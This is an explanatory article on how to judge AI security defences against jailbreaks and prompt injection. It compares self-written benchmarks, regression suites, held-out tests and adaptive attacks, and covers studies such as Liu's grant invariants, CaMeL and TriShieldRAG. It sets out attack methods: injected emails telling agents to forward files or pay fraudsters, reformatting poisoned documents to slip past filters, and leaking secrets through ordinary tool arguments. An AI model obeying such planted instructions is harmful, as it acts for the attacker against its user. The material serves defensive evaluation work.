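# Testing whether adversarial defences generalise beyond their own test sets, and reporting scores on self-written benchmarks

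## Defences, attack sets and the scores they produce

In AI security, a defence is any mechanism meant to stop attacks on an AI system, such as a trained model, a detector, or code that permits or refuses actions. Developers usually measure a defence by running a set of attacks against it and counting how many it stops. Scores near 100% are common, and often the same people wrote both the defence and the attacks. People who rely on such a score want to know how the defence will do against attacks outside the set, which the score does not directly measure.

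Most of the recent evidence comes from language models and from agents, which are language models connected to tools such as an email account or a command line. The two main kinds of attack are jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a jailbreak, the user gets a model to produce something its developer meant it to refuse, for instance by putting a request for dangerous instructions inside a story. In a prompt injection, an outsider plants text in data that the system reads, to make it follow the attacker instead of the user. For example, when a user asks an assistant to summarise an inbox, one of the emails might tell the assistant to forward the user's files to a stranger. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two by saying that a jailbreak works against the model designer's intent and an injection against the user's.

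AI agents are vulnerable to prompt injection because developers combine trusted instructions and outside data into a single input without clearly separating them, according to *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a 2025 post from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Sources define "prompt injection" differently. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, a widely used security reference, counts jailbreaking as one form of it, while *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) uses "direct prompt-injection" for a user getting round an app developer's restrictions. Two published rates for "prompt injection" may therefore count different attacks.

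### Four kinds of defence

The easiest defence to apply changes only the prompt, not the model. Prompt Sandwiching, a method Nasr and colleagues describe, repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, so that the original task comes last in the model's input.

Adversarial training changes the model itself. Developers generate attacks, pair them with the behaviour they want, and train the model on these pairs, hoping it will also resist attacks it never saw. StruQ, a defence against prompt injection, uses training attacks produced by a mixture of programmed heuristics and optimisation.

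A detector is a separate classifier that labels the main model's inputs or outputs as safe or unsafe. PromptGuard, a typical detector, is a small language model trained on ordinary prompts and known attacks. When a detector flags text, the system blocks it and returns a stock refusal.

Program code can also decide which actions go through. A payment guard might check the account number in every transfer an agent requests against a list the user has approved, and refuse any transfer to an account that isn't on it. The wording of a malicious email doesn't affect that check. Some designs get a related effect by limiting what a model reads. *TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a system named Cordon-MAS, in which the model that writes the final answer reads only claims that other agents have extracted from the retrieved documents and cross-checked. This blocks attacks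 that need the writing model to read persuasive raw text, but each query takes three or four model calls in sequence.

### What the scores count

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack attempts that reach the attacker's goal. The block rate is the share of attack cases that the defence stops. The two rates need not add up to 100%, because an attack that gets past a guard can still fail if the model ignores it.

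A report of an attack success rate (ASR) should include its denominator and the number of attempts allowed. CAISI tried five malicious tasks on an agent built on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and measured an average ASR of 57%. When the testers tried each attack 25 times against the same agent, the average rose to 80%. The average also combined tasks that differed greatly in harm. One had the agent send an innocuous email to a stranger, and another had it download and run a malicious script.

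The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless inputs or actions that the defence wrongly blocks. It belongs next to every block rate, because a defence that refuses everything has a perfect block rate but is unusable.

Interpreting any of these numbers requires a threat model, a statement of what the attacker knows, controls and wants, and what resources they have. For the payment guard, it might specify that the attacker can put any text into emails that the agent reads, cannot edit the list of approved accounts, knows the guard's code, wants money in their own account, and can send a thousand emails. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US standards institute NIST, similarly classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

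Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivially easy to refute. A threat model limits what both attackers and defenders can claim. An attacker who edits the approved list has shown something useful about the payment system, but has not broken a guard whose builders assumed that nobody could edit the list. Carlini and colleagues also hold defenders to Kerckhoffs' principle, an old security rule that one should assume the attacker knows how the mechanism works. A defender may keep a small secret, such as a cryptographic key, if it is easy to replace and nobody can extract it by querying the system.

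### One set of attacks, four uses

In an invented example, a team builds a guard for an agent that can send email, move files and make payments. The guard inspects each of the agent's tool calls and permits or refuses it. To test the guard, the team writes 20 templates, each for a different harmful action, and makes ten variants of each by changing details such as names, amounts and file paths. The guard blocks 190 of the resulting 200 attack calls. The team studies the ten misses, adds rules that catch them, runs the set again and reports a score of 200 out of 200. The team also runs 100 harmless calls, and the guard blocks none.

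Every number in that report is accurate, including the 100% block rate and the false positive rate of 0 out of 100. But the team used the same 200 calls for two purposes, and it published the score from the less informative one.

On the first run, the calls were a self-authored benchmark, meaning a test set written or selected by the people who built the defence being tested. The result, 190 of 200 (95%), was somewhat informative about the guard because the team had not yet seen which calls would get through. However, if the team did not think of an attack while writing the guard, it probably did not think of it while writing the test either.

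Once the team had written rules for the ten misses, the calls became a regression suite, a fixed set of cases that developers rerun after each change to check that what worked before still works. The expected score is now 200 of 200, and if next month's version scores 197, the team knows that it has broken something. The score is a conformance result, meaning that it shows the guard does what the team wrote it to do on cases they already knew.

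A held-out test uses attacks that the developers did not use to build, train or tune the defence. The team could have set aside five of its 20 templates before writing the guard, or asked another group to write calls without seeing the rules. Setting aside two variants of every template would have been a much weaker test, because the team would have learned nearly everything about those two from the other eight.

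In an adaptive evaluation, an attacker tries to defeat this particular guard. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defence has been completely specified, by an attacker who uses knowledge of the defence and is restricted only by the threat model. The paper likens a final adaptive attack to the final evaluation of a model on its test data. So if the team patches the guard in response to an attack, the patched guard is a new defence, and the attacker has to start again with knowledge of the patch.

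### Why ordinary test-set reasoning breaks down

In most of machine learning, a held-out random sample is enough to estimate how often a model makes errors. For example, counting a model's errors on a few thousand randomly drawn handwritten digits gives a good estimate of how often it misreads digits from the same source. This method requires that the quantity of interest be an average and that the population stay the same after the test, and attackers violate both conditions.

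Write *s*(*a*) = 1 if attack *a* reaches its goal and 0 if it fails. A test set drawn at random from some source *P* estimates the average

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim P}\,[s(a)],$$

whereas an attacker who can search is interested in

$$\max_{a \in A}\, s(a),$$

where *A* contains every attack that the threat model permits. One working attack makes the maximum 1, however small the average is. For image classifiers, Carlini and colleagues use a finer version: they take the worst permitted alteration of each image and then average over images. A few hundred or a few thousand samples are often enough to estimate an average, but no amount of plain sampling does the same for a maximum. In practice testers search for the worst case with the best attacks they have, so the error runs in one direction. If the search fails, the true worst case may be just as harmless as it looked, or it may be far worse.

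Carlini and colleagues illustrate the limits of random testing with a hypothetical system that fails once in a billion inputs. A tester who tries a million random inputs has just under a 0.1% chance (1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^1,000,000) of seeing even one failure, so they will almost certainly be unable to tell this system from one that never fails. An adversary who knows where to look may find a failure at once.

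The second condition, a stable population, fails because the attacker chooses each input after seeing what happened to the last one. If the guard refuses a transfer to an outside account, the attacker may try two smaller transfers, or add the account to the user's address book first so that the transfer looks familiar. The mix of attacks therefore changes in response to the guard, and the old block rate no longer describes the attacks that arrive. A user who wants an invoice paid does not adjust to the guard, so a random sample of real harmless traffic is a sound way to estimate an FPR. The team's 0 out of 100 would be the more conventional half of its report, provided that the 100 calls resemble what users actually do.

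CAISI measured how far apart the two kinds of number can be. It used AgentDojo, a public test framework in which an agent does office tasks while some of the data it reads contains an attack. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest of the framework's existing attacks succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for that model, using a random subset of the tasks in one simulated workplace. On tasks they had held back, the new attacks succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the framework's three other environments. The model is two years old and the exact figures are out of date, but both measurements used the same model, so the jump from 11% to 81% came from the attackers' effort.

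Testing a defence on other people's attacks does not remove the problem. Mohanty and colleagues built a three-layer defence for systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, and tested it on poisoned documents that other researchers had released. The ASR fell from 79% to 1%, but that result was accurate only for the one document layout tested. When they attacked their own defence by changing the documents' formatting but not the poisonous text, all 500 test documents got past the first layer, and the other two layers did not make up for it. The ASR on the same question collection was 62%, compared with 56% with no defence.

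Average scores over fixed attack sets are still of some use to a defender whose threat model includes only attackers who copy what they find online and move on when it fails. Many real attackers behave this way, and Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors are useful for blocking unsophisticated or opportunistic attempts. But a determined crowd gets much further. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that more than 400 participants made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 frontier models, and found at least one successful attack against every model.

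### Image classifiers, 2017 to 2020

Researchers first learned this lesson on image classifiers, where a long series of defences passed their developers' tests and then failed against attacks designed for them. These attacks use adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a classifier mislabels them. The usual way to make one is to compute which small change to the pixels would push the classifier towards an error, make that change, and repeat.

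Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, defeated all ten of the methods they examined for detecting adversarial images. One of these, by Grosse and colleagues, trained the classifier with an extra category for adversarial images. Carlini and Wagner rebuilt it and found that, on handwritten digits, it caught 98.5% of adversarial images that had not been used in training. They then ran the same attack algorithm directly against the defended classifier, and it succeeded every time, with alterations only about 10% larger than before. The defence had passed a held-out test, but the held-out attacks were generated in the same way as the training attacks and were not designed to evade the detector. On small colour photographs the method did badly even without an adaptive attacker, since catching 70% of the attacks meant flagging 40% of the ordinary images.

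A year later, Athalye and colleagues examined the nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, whose authors had claimed robustness against an attacker with full access to the model but had offered no mathematical proof. Seven relied on what the paper calls obfuscated gradients. These defences disrupted the calculation an attack program uses to work out which way to change the pixels, but images that fooled the model still existed and could be found by other methods. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and one partly.

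One of the six defences resized and padded each image at random before classifying it. Its builders had attacked it using a small, fixed set of resizing and padding patterns, which left its accuracy at 32.8%. They had dismissed an attack over a larger range of patterns as "computationally impossible", but Athalye and colleagues carried one out and reduced the accuracy to zero. The claims for the two remaining defences, both forms of adversarial training, held up but were modest. The better of the two classified 47% of the attacked images correctly.

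These results suggested that authors should run adaptive attacks themselves, and they began to. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, estimate that the share of defences tested this way rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then picked thirteen recent defences from the main conferences, almost all of which had come with an adaptive evaluation, and circumvented every one using well-known tools. Authors had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own.

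Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defences they tested, but they chose them to illustrate different ideas instead of drawing them at random, so the result does not estimate a failure rate for the field. They also allow that some versions of the broken techniques may improve robustness, and object only that nobody had shown it. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, a 2026 paper, still counts adversarial training as empirically robust, though it scales poorly to large models and does not carry over from one threat model to another. The same paper notes that mathematical guarantees of robustness usually hold only for alterations even smaller than ones a person would already fail to see.

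Language models are probably harder to test than image classifiers. An image researcher can limit the attacker to changing each pixel by at most a fixed amount, so everyone can agree on what counts as a break. Text has no such obvious limit, and *Position* (2025), a critical assessment of the field, argues that attacks on language models are less clearly defined, harder to solve and harder to evaluate than the older problems. Automated attacks are also weaker on language models. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to get past all twelve language-model defences they re-tested, and they report that skilled people still routinely beat the automated methods. Surviving an automated attack is therefore weaker evidence of robustness for a language model than for an image classifier.

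All of the broken image defences tried either to make a neural network classify correctly or to recognise inputs that would fool one. Athalye and colleagues deliberately left out two defences that came with proofs, and none of the three studies tested a program that checks an action against a list. These failures are directly relevant to detectors and adversarially trained models, but they apply to the payment guard only to the extent that it depends on something learned.

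## Deciding whether the score tests a programmed rule or a learned behaviour

The same perfect score can come from program code or from a language model, but the reasons for trusting the next decision are very different. In *ToolGuardian*, Ravindran and Deochake (2026) wrote a policy for what an agent may do with its tools and implemented it in three ways: as logical rules for a solver, as Python code, and as a prompt telling a language model how to judge each case. All three versions decided all 20 test scenarios correctly. An engineer can work out from the rules or the Python what will happen in a 21st scenario, but has to run the language model to find out. The model's answers also depend on how much guidance the prompt contains. When Ravindran and Deochake removed the explicit rules from the prompt and kept the facts of each case, the model got 15 of the 20 right.

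### Sorting a defence

A tester can classify a defence by finding out what it checks, which path through the system the check is on, and whether the check depends on the wording of an attack or the effect of an action.

One way to settle what a defence checks is to write down the exact condition under which it refuses and look for any term that calls for judgement. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, describes an assistant that handles email and payments under three policies: a daily limit on transfers to any one recipient, a ban on sending anything after the user revokes access, and a ban on emailing personal data to anyone outside an approved list. A program can check the daily limit by keeping a running total for each recipient, and revocation by storing a flag. It cannot check the policy on personal data exactly, because something has to judge whether an email contains personal data,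 and that judge will sometimes be wrong. Ray shows that no wrapper or ensemble working from the same information, however well coded, can beat the best trade-off between missed violations and false alarms that this information allows. A team that wanted an exact rule could refuse every email to an unapproved recipient, but this would also block harmless emails.

A check can stop only the actions that pass through it. If a payment guard inspects calls to the payment tool, but the agent also has a browser logged in to the same bank, a perfect record on payment calls leaves the browser untested. The tester should list every route to the harmful effect and mark the ones the check covers.

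A tester can keep the action the same and change the text that led to it, to see whether the guard's check depends on effect or wording. If the guard makes the same decision about a £900 transfer whether the email behind it was polite, threatening or in Welsh, the check depends on the effect. If rewording the email can change the decision, the check depends at least partly on the wording.

The answers divide defences into three kinds. An enforced invariant is a property that program code checks on every action passing through it, whatever text led to the action. The payment guard's list of approved accounts is an example. An explicit heuristic rule is also program code, but it checks for signs that tend to accompany attacks, such as a known phrase, a suspicious pattern or a score above some threshold. Learned robustness is resistance that a model acquired from training examples, and no stated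 rule guarantees it.

| Kind of defence | What an attacker needs | What a perfect score on known cases supports |
|---|---|---|
| Enforced invariant | A harmful action that the policy permits, a route round the check, or a bug | The code follows its specification on those cases |
| Explicit heuristic rule | An attack that lacks the sign | The known attacks carry the sign |
| Learned robustness | An input that the model misjudges | The model handles those inputs, and perhaps similar ones |

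Real products mix these kinds, so it is better to sort each component than the product as a whole.

### Explicit rules that are not invariants

People sometimes assume that a rule written in code must be an invariant. TriShieldRAG, the three-layer defence against poisoned documents that Mohanty and colleagues built and then broke, is a good counterexample, because its first layer consists of published formulas with fixed thresholds. One of them gives each document a pattern score,

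$$pa = \min\,[\,1,\; 0.4\,q + 0.5\,v + 0.3\,b\,],$$

where *q* is 1 if the document is short and contains a question-like sentence, *v* is 1 if it contains the exact question that the attacker is targeting, and *b* is 1 if it contains a stock assurance such as "verified records". Each is otherwise 0. Other formulas score repetitive text and documents unlike the rest of the collection. The layer blocks any document whose combined score reaches 0.5.

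Every poisoned document in the released attack scored exactly 0.500, all of it from *v*. The layer caught these documents only because the code tests for "at least 0.5" instead of "more than 0.5". The original attackers had put the question at the front of each document so that the retriever would retrieve the document. When Mohanty and colleagues left the question out and gave each document an ordinary title, the pattern score dropped to zero and the repetition score stayed between 0.10 and 0.31, below the threshold, so all 500 documents got through. The evasion required no optimisation or access to the retriever, and Mohanty and colleagues say that an attacker needed only to have read the specification.

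The first layer never let in a document that contained the targeted question word for word. But an attacker can leave the question out, so this guarantee gives very little protection. Invariants and heuristics can both be deterministic, published and correctly coded, but an invariant checks for the harm itself or for something the harm requires. For example, a transfer to an unapproved account has to name the account. A heuristic checks for a habit of past attackers, which future attackers can drop.

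A learned component can score as well as a programmed rule. In *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) built a system in which one agent retrieves documents, a second reviews the task, and an Executor carries out approved actions on a database. They also tried adding an Observer, a language model that removes forged claims that somebody has already approved the task. In a separate test on 60 tasks, each with a clean and a poisoned version, the Observer gave every clean case an injection score of 0 and every poisoned case a score of 1. Safin and colleagues attribute this to their blatant injections, and they warn against extrapolating the result to an attacker who adapts. The Executor's authorisation check also had a perfect record in their tests, but they don't apply the same warning to it because it never reads the retrieved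 documents.

### One invariant, step by step

Liu (2026), in *From Tool Connection to Execution Control*, studies invariants for agents that reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting the two. The central rule is that an action goes ahead only if a live grant matches the caller, the capability and the resource. A grant is a record, in a store that outside text cannot edit, that a certain caller may do a certain thing to a certain resource. Leaving aside a further match on the scope of the permission, the rule is

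$$\text{permit}(p, c, r, t) \iff \text{some grant active at time } t \text{ has caller } p,\ \text{capability } c \text{ and resource } r.$$

Suppose Dana's agent has permission to write to the file *reports/march*, and it reads a web page containing an instruction to copy a customer list into a public folder.

1. The agent requests the write. The host system attaches Dana's identity to the request, and the language model has no say in this.
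2. The adapter, the piece of code that connects the runtime to the file system, works out which file the write would really touch. A misleading path, or a parameter claiming that this is the March report, makes no difference.
3. The runtime looks for an active grant that lets Dana write to that file. An expired or revoked grant does not count. It finds none and refuses.
4. If there had been a grant, and if writes also needed the user's approval, the runtime would now have requested it. Approval cannot stand in for a missing grant, so the write would have failed even if Dana had absent-mindedly clicked "yes".
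5. The runtime records who attempted what, and why it refused.

The rule covers new wording because it doesn't take the web page's text as input. Two differently worded pages that lead to the same write get the same decision, so there is no need to sample wordings. The attacker can still search for the worst case, but only among the actions that Dana's grants permit rather than all possible texts.

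Not every policy can take this form. Ray considers a guard that must decide before each irreversible action, block every violation and never interfere with a compliant run. Such a guard can enforce only what computer scientists call safety properties, which are policies where each violation happens at a definite moment. Formally, a policy *P* is a set of permitted infinite sequences of actions, and it is a safety property if every sequence *x* outside *P* has a finite beginning that no continuation can bring back into *P*. The guard must also be able to detect the moment of violation from the information it has. "Every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" is not a safety property. When the agent proposes a payment, the guard cannot determine whether a confirmation will come, and it can't take the payment back if none does.

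The daily limit on transfers passes. The guard keeps a total for each recipient and each day, and permits a new transfer of amount *v* only if

$$\text{spent} + v \le \text{limit}.$$

An attacker therefore gains nothing by splitting one large transfer into two smaller ones to the same recipient, but might gain by spreading the money over several recipients. The rule also depends on a trustworthy clock, since a false date would start a new total.

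Liu's rule has similar dependencies, which Liu lists. The host, identity settings, approval channel, grant store and adapters must all be trustworthy. The adapters must accurately report what they do and which resource they will touch. A malicious adapter running in the same process as the runtime could call the runtime's internal functions or change its stored data. The action must also pass through the check, and Liu does not claim to cover arbitrary JavaScript, direct input and output through the operating system, or every route through an external server. Finally, the grants must match what the user wants, because if somebody gives Dana's agent permission to write anywhere, the check will allow it.

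### Liu's eight invariants

Several of Liu's eight invariants are parts of the grant rule. Others prevent a tool's description from creating authority, stop one caller from using another caller's handle (an opaque reference to stored data), and restrict which destinations may receive personal data. Approvals work only once, and each refusal must leave a record.

Two systems enforce all eight invariants. The first, HCP, is a single runtime that manages grants, data and tasks. The other is a gateway that checks an access-control list and shares none of HCP's policy or runtime code. A script sent each system 25 legitimate workflows and 18 requests that each violate one of the invariants. Liu ran the same cases on weaker configurations for comparison.

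| Configuration | Attacks that succeeded (of 18) | Harmless workflows completed (of 25) |
|---|---|---|
| Connection only, no authorisation | 18 | 25 |
| Connection controls, operator approves every prompt | 11 | 24 |
| Connection controls, operator declines high-risk prompts | 3, and 1 inconclusive | 14 |
| HCP | 0 | 25 |
| Gateway with access-control list | 0 | 25 |

The connection controls included approval prompts, a check on who owns a resource, and a scan of tool descriptions that only issued warnings. Under the approving operator, they refused one harmless workflow, a read that the owner had delegated to someone else. The grant rule allows this read because a delegate can hold a grant for another person's resource.

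Liu describes the cases as "deterministic property tests, not independent samples from an attack population". Liu chose each of the 18 because it breaks a stated property, for instance by presenting another user's handle, and the script makes the request whether or not the text behind it would fool a real model. A score of 18 out of 18 therefore shows conformance in those chosen situations and does not estimate a block rate. Liu also wrote both systems and the cases. The agreement between HCP and the gateway makes some coding mistakes less likely, but it does not guard against violations that Liu never thought of.

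In a second experiment, language models made the requests. Liu ran GPT-6.1 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro on 24 AgentDojo tasks, with malicious text in the data that the agents read. Without a guard, DeepSeek reached the attacker's goal in four sessions, which included a transfer to the attacker and a phishing link sent to a colleague. With the guards in place, DeepSeek still attempted such goals, but the gateway blocked all seven attacker-directed calls it received, and HCP blocked all three it received. GPT never attempted the attacker's goal, although the text reached it in 141 of 144 sessions, so its runs are not evidence that the guards work. In a follow-up with three other models, the attacker could revise the text once after a failure, but no model attempted the goal, even without a guard.

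Only ten calls were blocked, and the drop in successful attacks was not statistically significant. But under the grant rule, all ten should fail, so the experiment mostly confirms that a live agent's calls reached the check.

In tests with real tool servers, Liu found a leak that the grant rule does not prevent. An agent that may read a secret and may also write to a certain outside address can read the secret and send it there as an ordinary plain-text argument in the body of a call. Each call matches a grant, so both guards allow it, and the secret gets out just as it would with an unguarded agent. HCP's restriction on personal data applies when data moves by handle through a managed transfer. Once the agent has read the text itself, the runtime has no record of where the words in a later call came from.

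Liu tried two repairs. A session budget blocks outside sends after a sensitive read, which stops the leak but also blocks an unrelated note that the user wanted to send. Sealed reads give the agent a handle instead of the text, so the agent cannot paste the secret into another call, and unrelated work continues. They do not help if the agent learned the secret some other way, and they hide the text even from a user with a legitimate reason to see it. Neither repair worked when the secret was mislabelled or unlabelled.

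### Where the policy comes from

An invariant enforces whatever policy it receives, so a test can become circular if the policy comes from the test's own labels. Safin and colleagues disclose that this happened in their main experiments. They labelled 24 of their 60 tasks unsafe, and the Executor consulted a policy that mirrored those labels. They then replaced the reviewing agent with a compromised routine that forges approvals. Every unsafe task reached execution without the authorisation check, and none did with it. Given that policy, this result was guaranteed as long as the code worked, so Safin and colleagues present it as evidence that the system enforced the supplied policy, not that it could identify unsafe actions independently.

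Safin and colleagues repeated the experiment with a handwritten policy listing which actions may touch which resources. This policy received only the proposed action and its scope, never the labels, but it agreed with the labels on all 60 tasks and again let no unsafe task through. The result therefore did not depend on copying the labels. But the same group wrote the tasks and both policies, so the two policies probably share the group's blind spots, and the group accepts that the agreement does not show the policy to be correct. In a stronger version, an outsider would write the policy from a description of the agent's job before seeing any of the tasks.

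The study also tested the policy separately from a second safeguard, a signed approval that the Executor required for each task. When the attacker held the signing key, the policy alone stopped every attack and the signature alone stopped none. A valid signature shows who issued an approval but not whether the action is allowed. A reader assessing a defence described as using "cryptographically signed approvals" therefore needs to know which component refused the attacks in the test.

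A defence can also be given the answer key less visibly. In Liu's AgentDojo runs, the guards held grants for every read-only tool, plus the writes that the benchmark's reference solution performs. Almost any other write therefore counts as unauthorised, including nearly everything an attacker might want. Liu rightly calls this an idealised policy, because a deployed agent has no reference solution to draw its grants from.

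Mohanty and colleagues found a similar problem in the second layer of their own defence, which ranks documents by a trust score in which the source counts for 45%. In the experiments, the malicious documents carried the source label "POISONED", so they received a source rating of 0.1, compared with 0.5 for ordinary documents. Mohanty and colleagues admit that this assumes the system can already tell which documents came from an attacker, which is the problem the defence was supposed to solve. A tester should therefore establish who supplies each piece of information a guard uses, both in the test and in deployment.

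### CaMeL and the separation of control from data

Liu's grants limit which actions an agent may take, while Debenedetti and colleagues' CaMeL design (2025) limits what untrusted text can influence. *CaMeLoT* (2026), an extension of CaMeL, describes the original design as two language models combined with an interpreter that tracks where each piece of data came from.

Suppose a user tells the agent to pay the invoice that the plumber emailed today. A planning model receives this request but not the email. It writes a short program, in a restricted form of Python, that finds the email, extracts the amount and account number, and makes the payment. The interpreter runs the program and calls the tools. To extract the amount and account number, it passes the email to a quarantined model, which returns those values but cannot call tools or send instructions back to the planner. If the email also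 contains an instruction to forward the user's files, the agent does not forward them, because the program has no step that forwards files.

This protects the control flow, which is the choice and order of the agent's actions. The data flow, which is the values that go into those actions, needs separate protection because the email can still contain a fraudulent account number. CaMeL's interpreter therefore tags each value with its source and with who may read it, and runs policy functions on the tags whenever the program calls a tool. A policy might block payment to any account number that came from an email unless the number is already on the approved list. Without such a policy, the program would run as planned and still pay the fraudster.

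*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) points out that the protection of control flow is an invariant only if the quarantined model controls no part of that flow. For example, if the program pays at once when the email is urgent and otherwise checks with the user, whoever wrote the email chooses the branch. A tester should look for such branches in the generated programs.

Optional relaxations need the same attention. According to *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a related system called FIDES can let values with few possible settings, such as yes or no, pass a policy because they can exert only limited influence. The published evaluation of FIDES kept this option switched off, so its score does not cover deployments with the option switched on.

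*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that CaMeL is substantially more secure on AgentDojo than Prompt Sandwiching and two other common defences, and loses comparatively little usefulness. The loss probably depends heavily on the tasks. A planner that never sees the data struggles when the data determines what to do next, as when a user tells the agent to work through a checklist in a shared document. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, finds that most defences cannot support tasks that depend on context in this way. A benchmark with few such tasks will understate how much usefulness an agent loses when its planner is separated from the data.

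### How invariants fail

The most basic failure is a missing rule. Ravindran and Deochake removed only the rules about combinations of actions from their Python version. The program still decided all 12 single-action scenarios correctly, but it allowed four of the eight multi-step workflows that it should have blocked. In one workflow that the full policy blocks, an agent reads database records and then updates a project on GitHub, an outside service. Each step is acceptable on its own, but together they can carry private records out of the organisation. The weakened program was just as predictable as the full one, and Ravindran and Deochake point out that a deterministic program is not necessarily correct.

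An action can also reach its target by an unchecked path, like the browser that is logged in to the bank. In HCP, one function returns only a description of a stored item and another returns its content, and Liu's confidentiality claim covers only the content. If the description includes a patient's name, the name can leak without violating the stated invariant.

Implementation faults are often small. Liu used a probe to show that if the guards ignored letter case when comparing identities, they could let in a different recipient. Liu also altered a copy of HCP so that it used the caller's description of a resource instead of working out the real one, and the altered copy allowed an unauthorised read.

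Sometimes everything works as specified, but the policy permits a harmful action. Examples are Liu's leak through an ordinary argument, a payment of the wrong amount to an approved supplier, and the deletion of a file that the agent had permission to delete. More attack cases of the existing kind will not reveal such harm, because the guard correctly follows rules that permit the action. The tester has to start from the permissions and work out the worst that someone could do with them.

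Lost usefulness is the easiest failure to overlook in a report about attacks. On Liu's AgentDojo tasks with no malicious text, GPT completed 19 of 24 tasks unguarded, 16 behind the gateway and 17 behind HCP. The three models in the follow-up completed 68 of 69 without a guard, compared with 60 of 68 and 59 of 67 with one. Liu checked whether the guards had been refusing trivial variations, such as a date in another format. Of 241 refused writes in the two studies, only one was equivalent to an action in the reference solution, while 219 differed from it in substance. Differences in format therefore explain few of the refusals, but a meeting with a different title may still suit the user, and a guard that checks only against the reference solution will refuse it. Ravindran and Deochake, who also used their rules to decide which tools to admit, found a more severe loss. With the fullest evidence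 about each tool, the logical rules rejected two of eight harmless tools and restricted the other six.

### Whether a perfect score on an invariant is trivial

A sceptic could object that a perfect score on any of these tests is no achievement, because the code refuses what its author programmed it to refuse. The objection is nearly right for the experiment with the label-derived policy, where only a bug could have produced a different score.

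The usual reply is that bugs are common and that a suite of known cases will catch them. Liu's ablations can be used to check this. Liu made 16 copies of HCP, each with one mechanism removed, and ran all 43 cases on every copy. In nine of the 16, at least one new attack succeeded. Removing the grant check let six through. If a programmer had accidentally left out any of those nine mechanisms, the benchmark would have exposed the mistake.

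The other seven removals let no new attack through. One of them was the audit log, which keeps evidence but blocks nothing. Removing the approval step left three attack cases inconclusive, which would have alerted someone. But removing any one of the other five checks, including the one that works out the real resource, would have left HCP's headline scores unchanged at 18 out of 18 and 25 out of 25. Liu had written a separate targeted test for each of these five checks, and those tests did reveal the damage.

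So the reply succeeds only for mistakes that some case in the suite can detect. Software engineers check this deliberately through mutation testing, in which they break one check at a time and confirm that some test fails. Ravindran and Deochake recommend mutation testing for policies like theirs, along with scenarios written by independent authors, because they designed their own 20 scenarios alongside the rules and regard the perfect score as a sign that the code matches the specification. Developers give readers much more information than the score alone if they also report which checks cause a test to fail when broken.

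The harmless cases also keep the test from being trivial. Together, Liu's two results show that the rules can tell some legitimate requests from forbidden ones, but this is a modest finding because one person chose both sets.

A score just short of perfect means something different for an invariant than for a detector. Developers may reasonably accept a detector that stops 17 of 18 attacks and try to improve the average. The same score from an invariant means that the code has a bug or the policy has a gap, and an attacker can repeat the call that got through as often as they like. The developers should find the cause before release, and any rule they add to catch that call will need new test cases.

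## Finding out whether the defence was fitted to its own test set

Developers should fix the gaps they find in a guard. They usually run their attack set, read the cases that got through, add rules or training examples to deal with them, and run the set again. This normally improves the guard, but the last score, unlike the first, is measured on attacks the developers have already used to improve it. Some reports give only the last score.

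The team with 200 attack calls went through the loop once. Suppose its ten misses all came from one template, in which the agent empties a folder by synchronising it with an empty one instead of deleting the files. One repair is to refuse that exact command. Another is to work out which files any command would remove, and refuse it if the user has not approved their removal. Both repairs bring the score to 200 out of 200, but an attacker can get round the first with a different copying tool, while the second also covers attacks that nobody on the team has thought of.

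The team learns little from the rerun, even if every repair is sound. If the new rules only add refusals, the guard's block rate on similar unseen attacks cannot have fallen. It lies between the old rate, estimated at about 95% from the first run, and 100%, and the guard would score 200 out of 200 on the rerun wherever in that range its true rate lies. Retraining a learned detector gives even less assurance, because the new training examples can also make it miss attacks it used to catch.

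The closest parallel in ordinary software is automated program repair, in which a tool edits faulty code until it passes every test in a suite. Smith and colleagues studied the resulting overfitting in 2015. If a sorting function fails on one list, a tool can make the test pass by fixing the sorting or by making the function return the expected answer for that particular list. Both repairs pass the suite, and only tests that the tool did not use can tell them apart. Human programmers usually understand the fault and write better repairs than that, but rerunning the same suite cannot confirm that they have.

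### ActiveSecHarness: 124 blocked, then 132

*From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues, 2026) is unusual in reporting scores from both the start and the end of the development loop. The team's system, ActiveSecHarness, guards coding agents, which edit files, run commands and download packages. Its core is program code that checks each tool call and, for example, refuses to unpack an archive that would write files outside the project folder. The team wrote 252 fixtures, or prepared test cases, of which 132 are attacks and 120 are ordinary engineering tasks.

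In the first reported run, the guard blocked 124 of the 132 attacks (93.9%) and none of the ordinary tasks. Hegelich and colleagues then read the eight misses. One was a Mac program disguised as a Python file, three were documents or images with active scripts inside, and one was a cloud password written without quotation marks. The last three passed a malicious command to a program that only prints text. The team added five rules and ran the set again. The guard then blocked all 132 attacks and none of the ordinary tasks.

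The preprint calls the first result an "unfitted out-of-sample audit" and the second "post-audit functional conformance". The second label is accurate. The project uses the fixtures as a regression suite, so any change that breaks an attack fixture invalidates the build.

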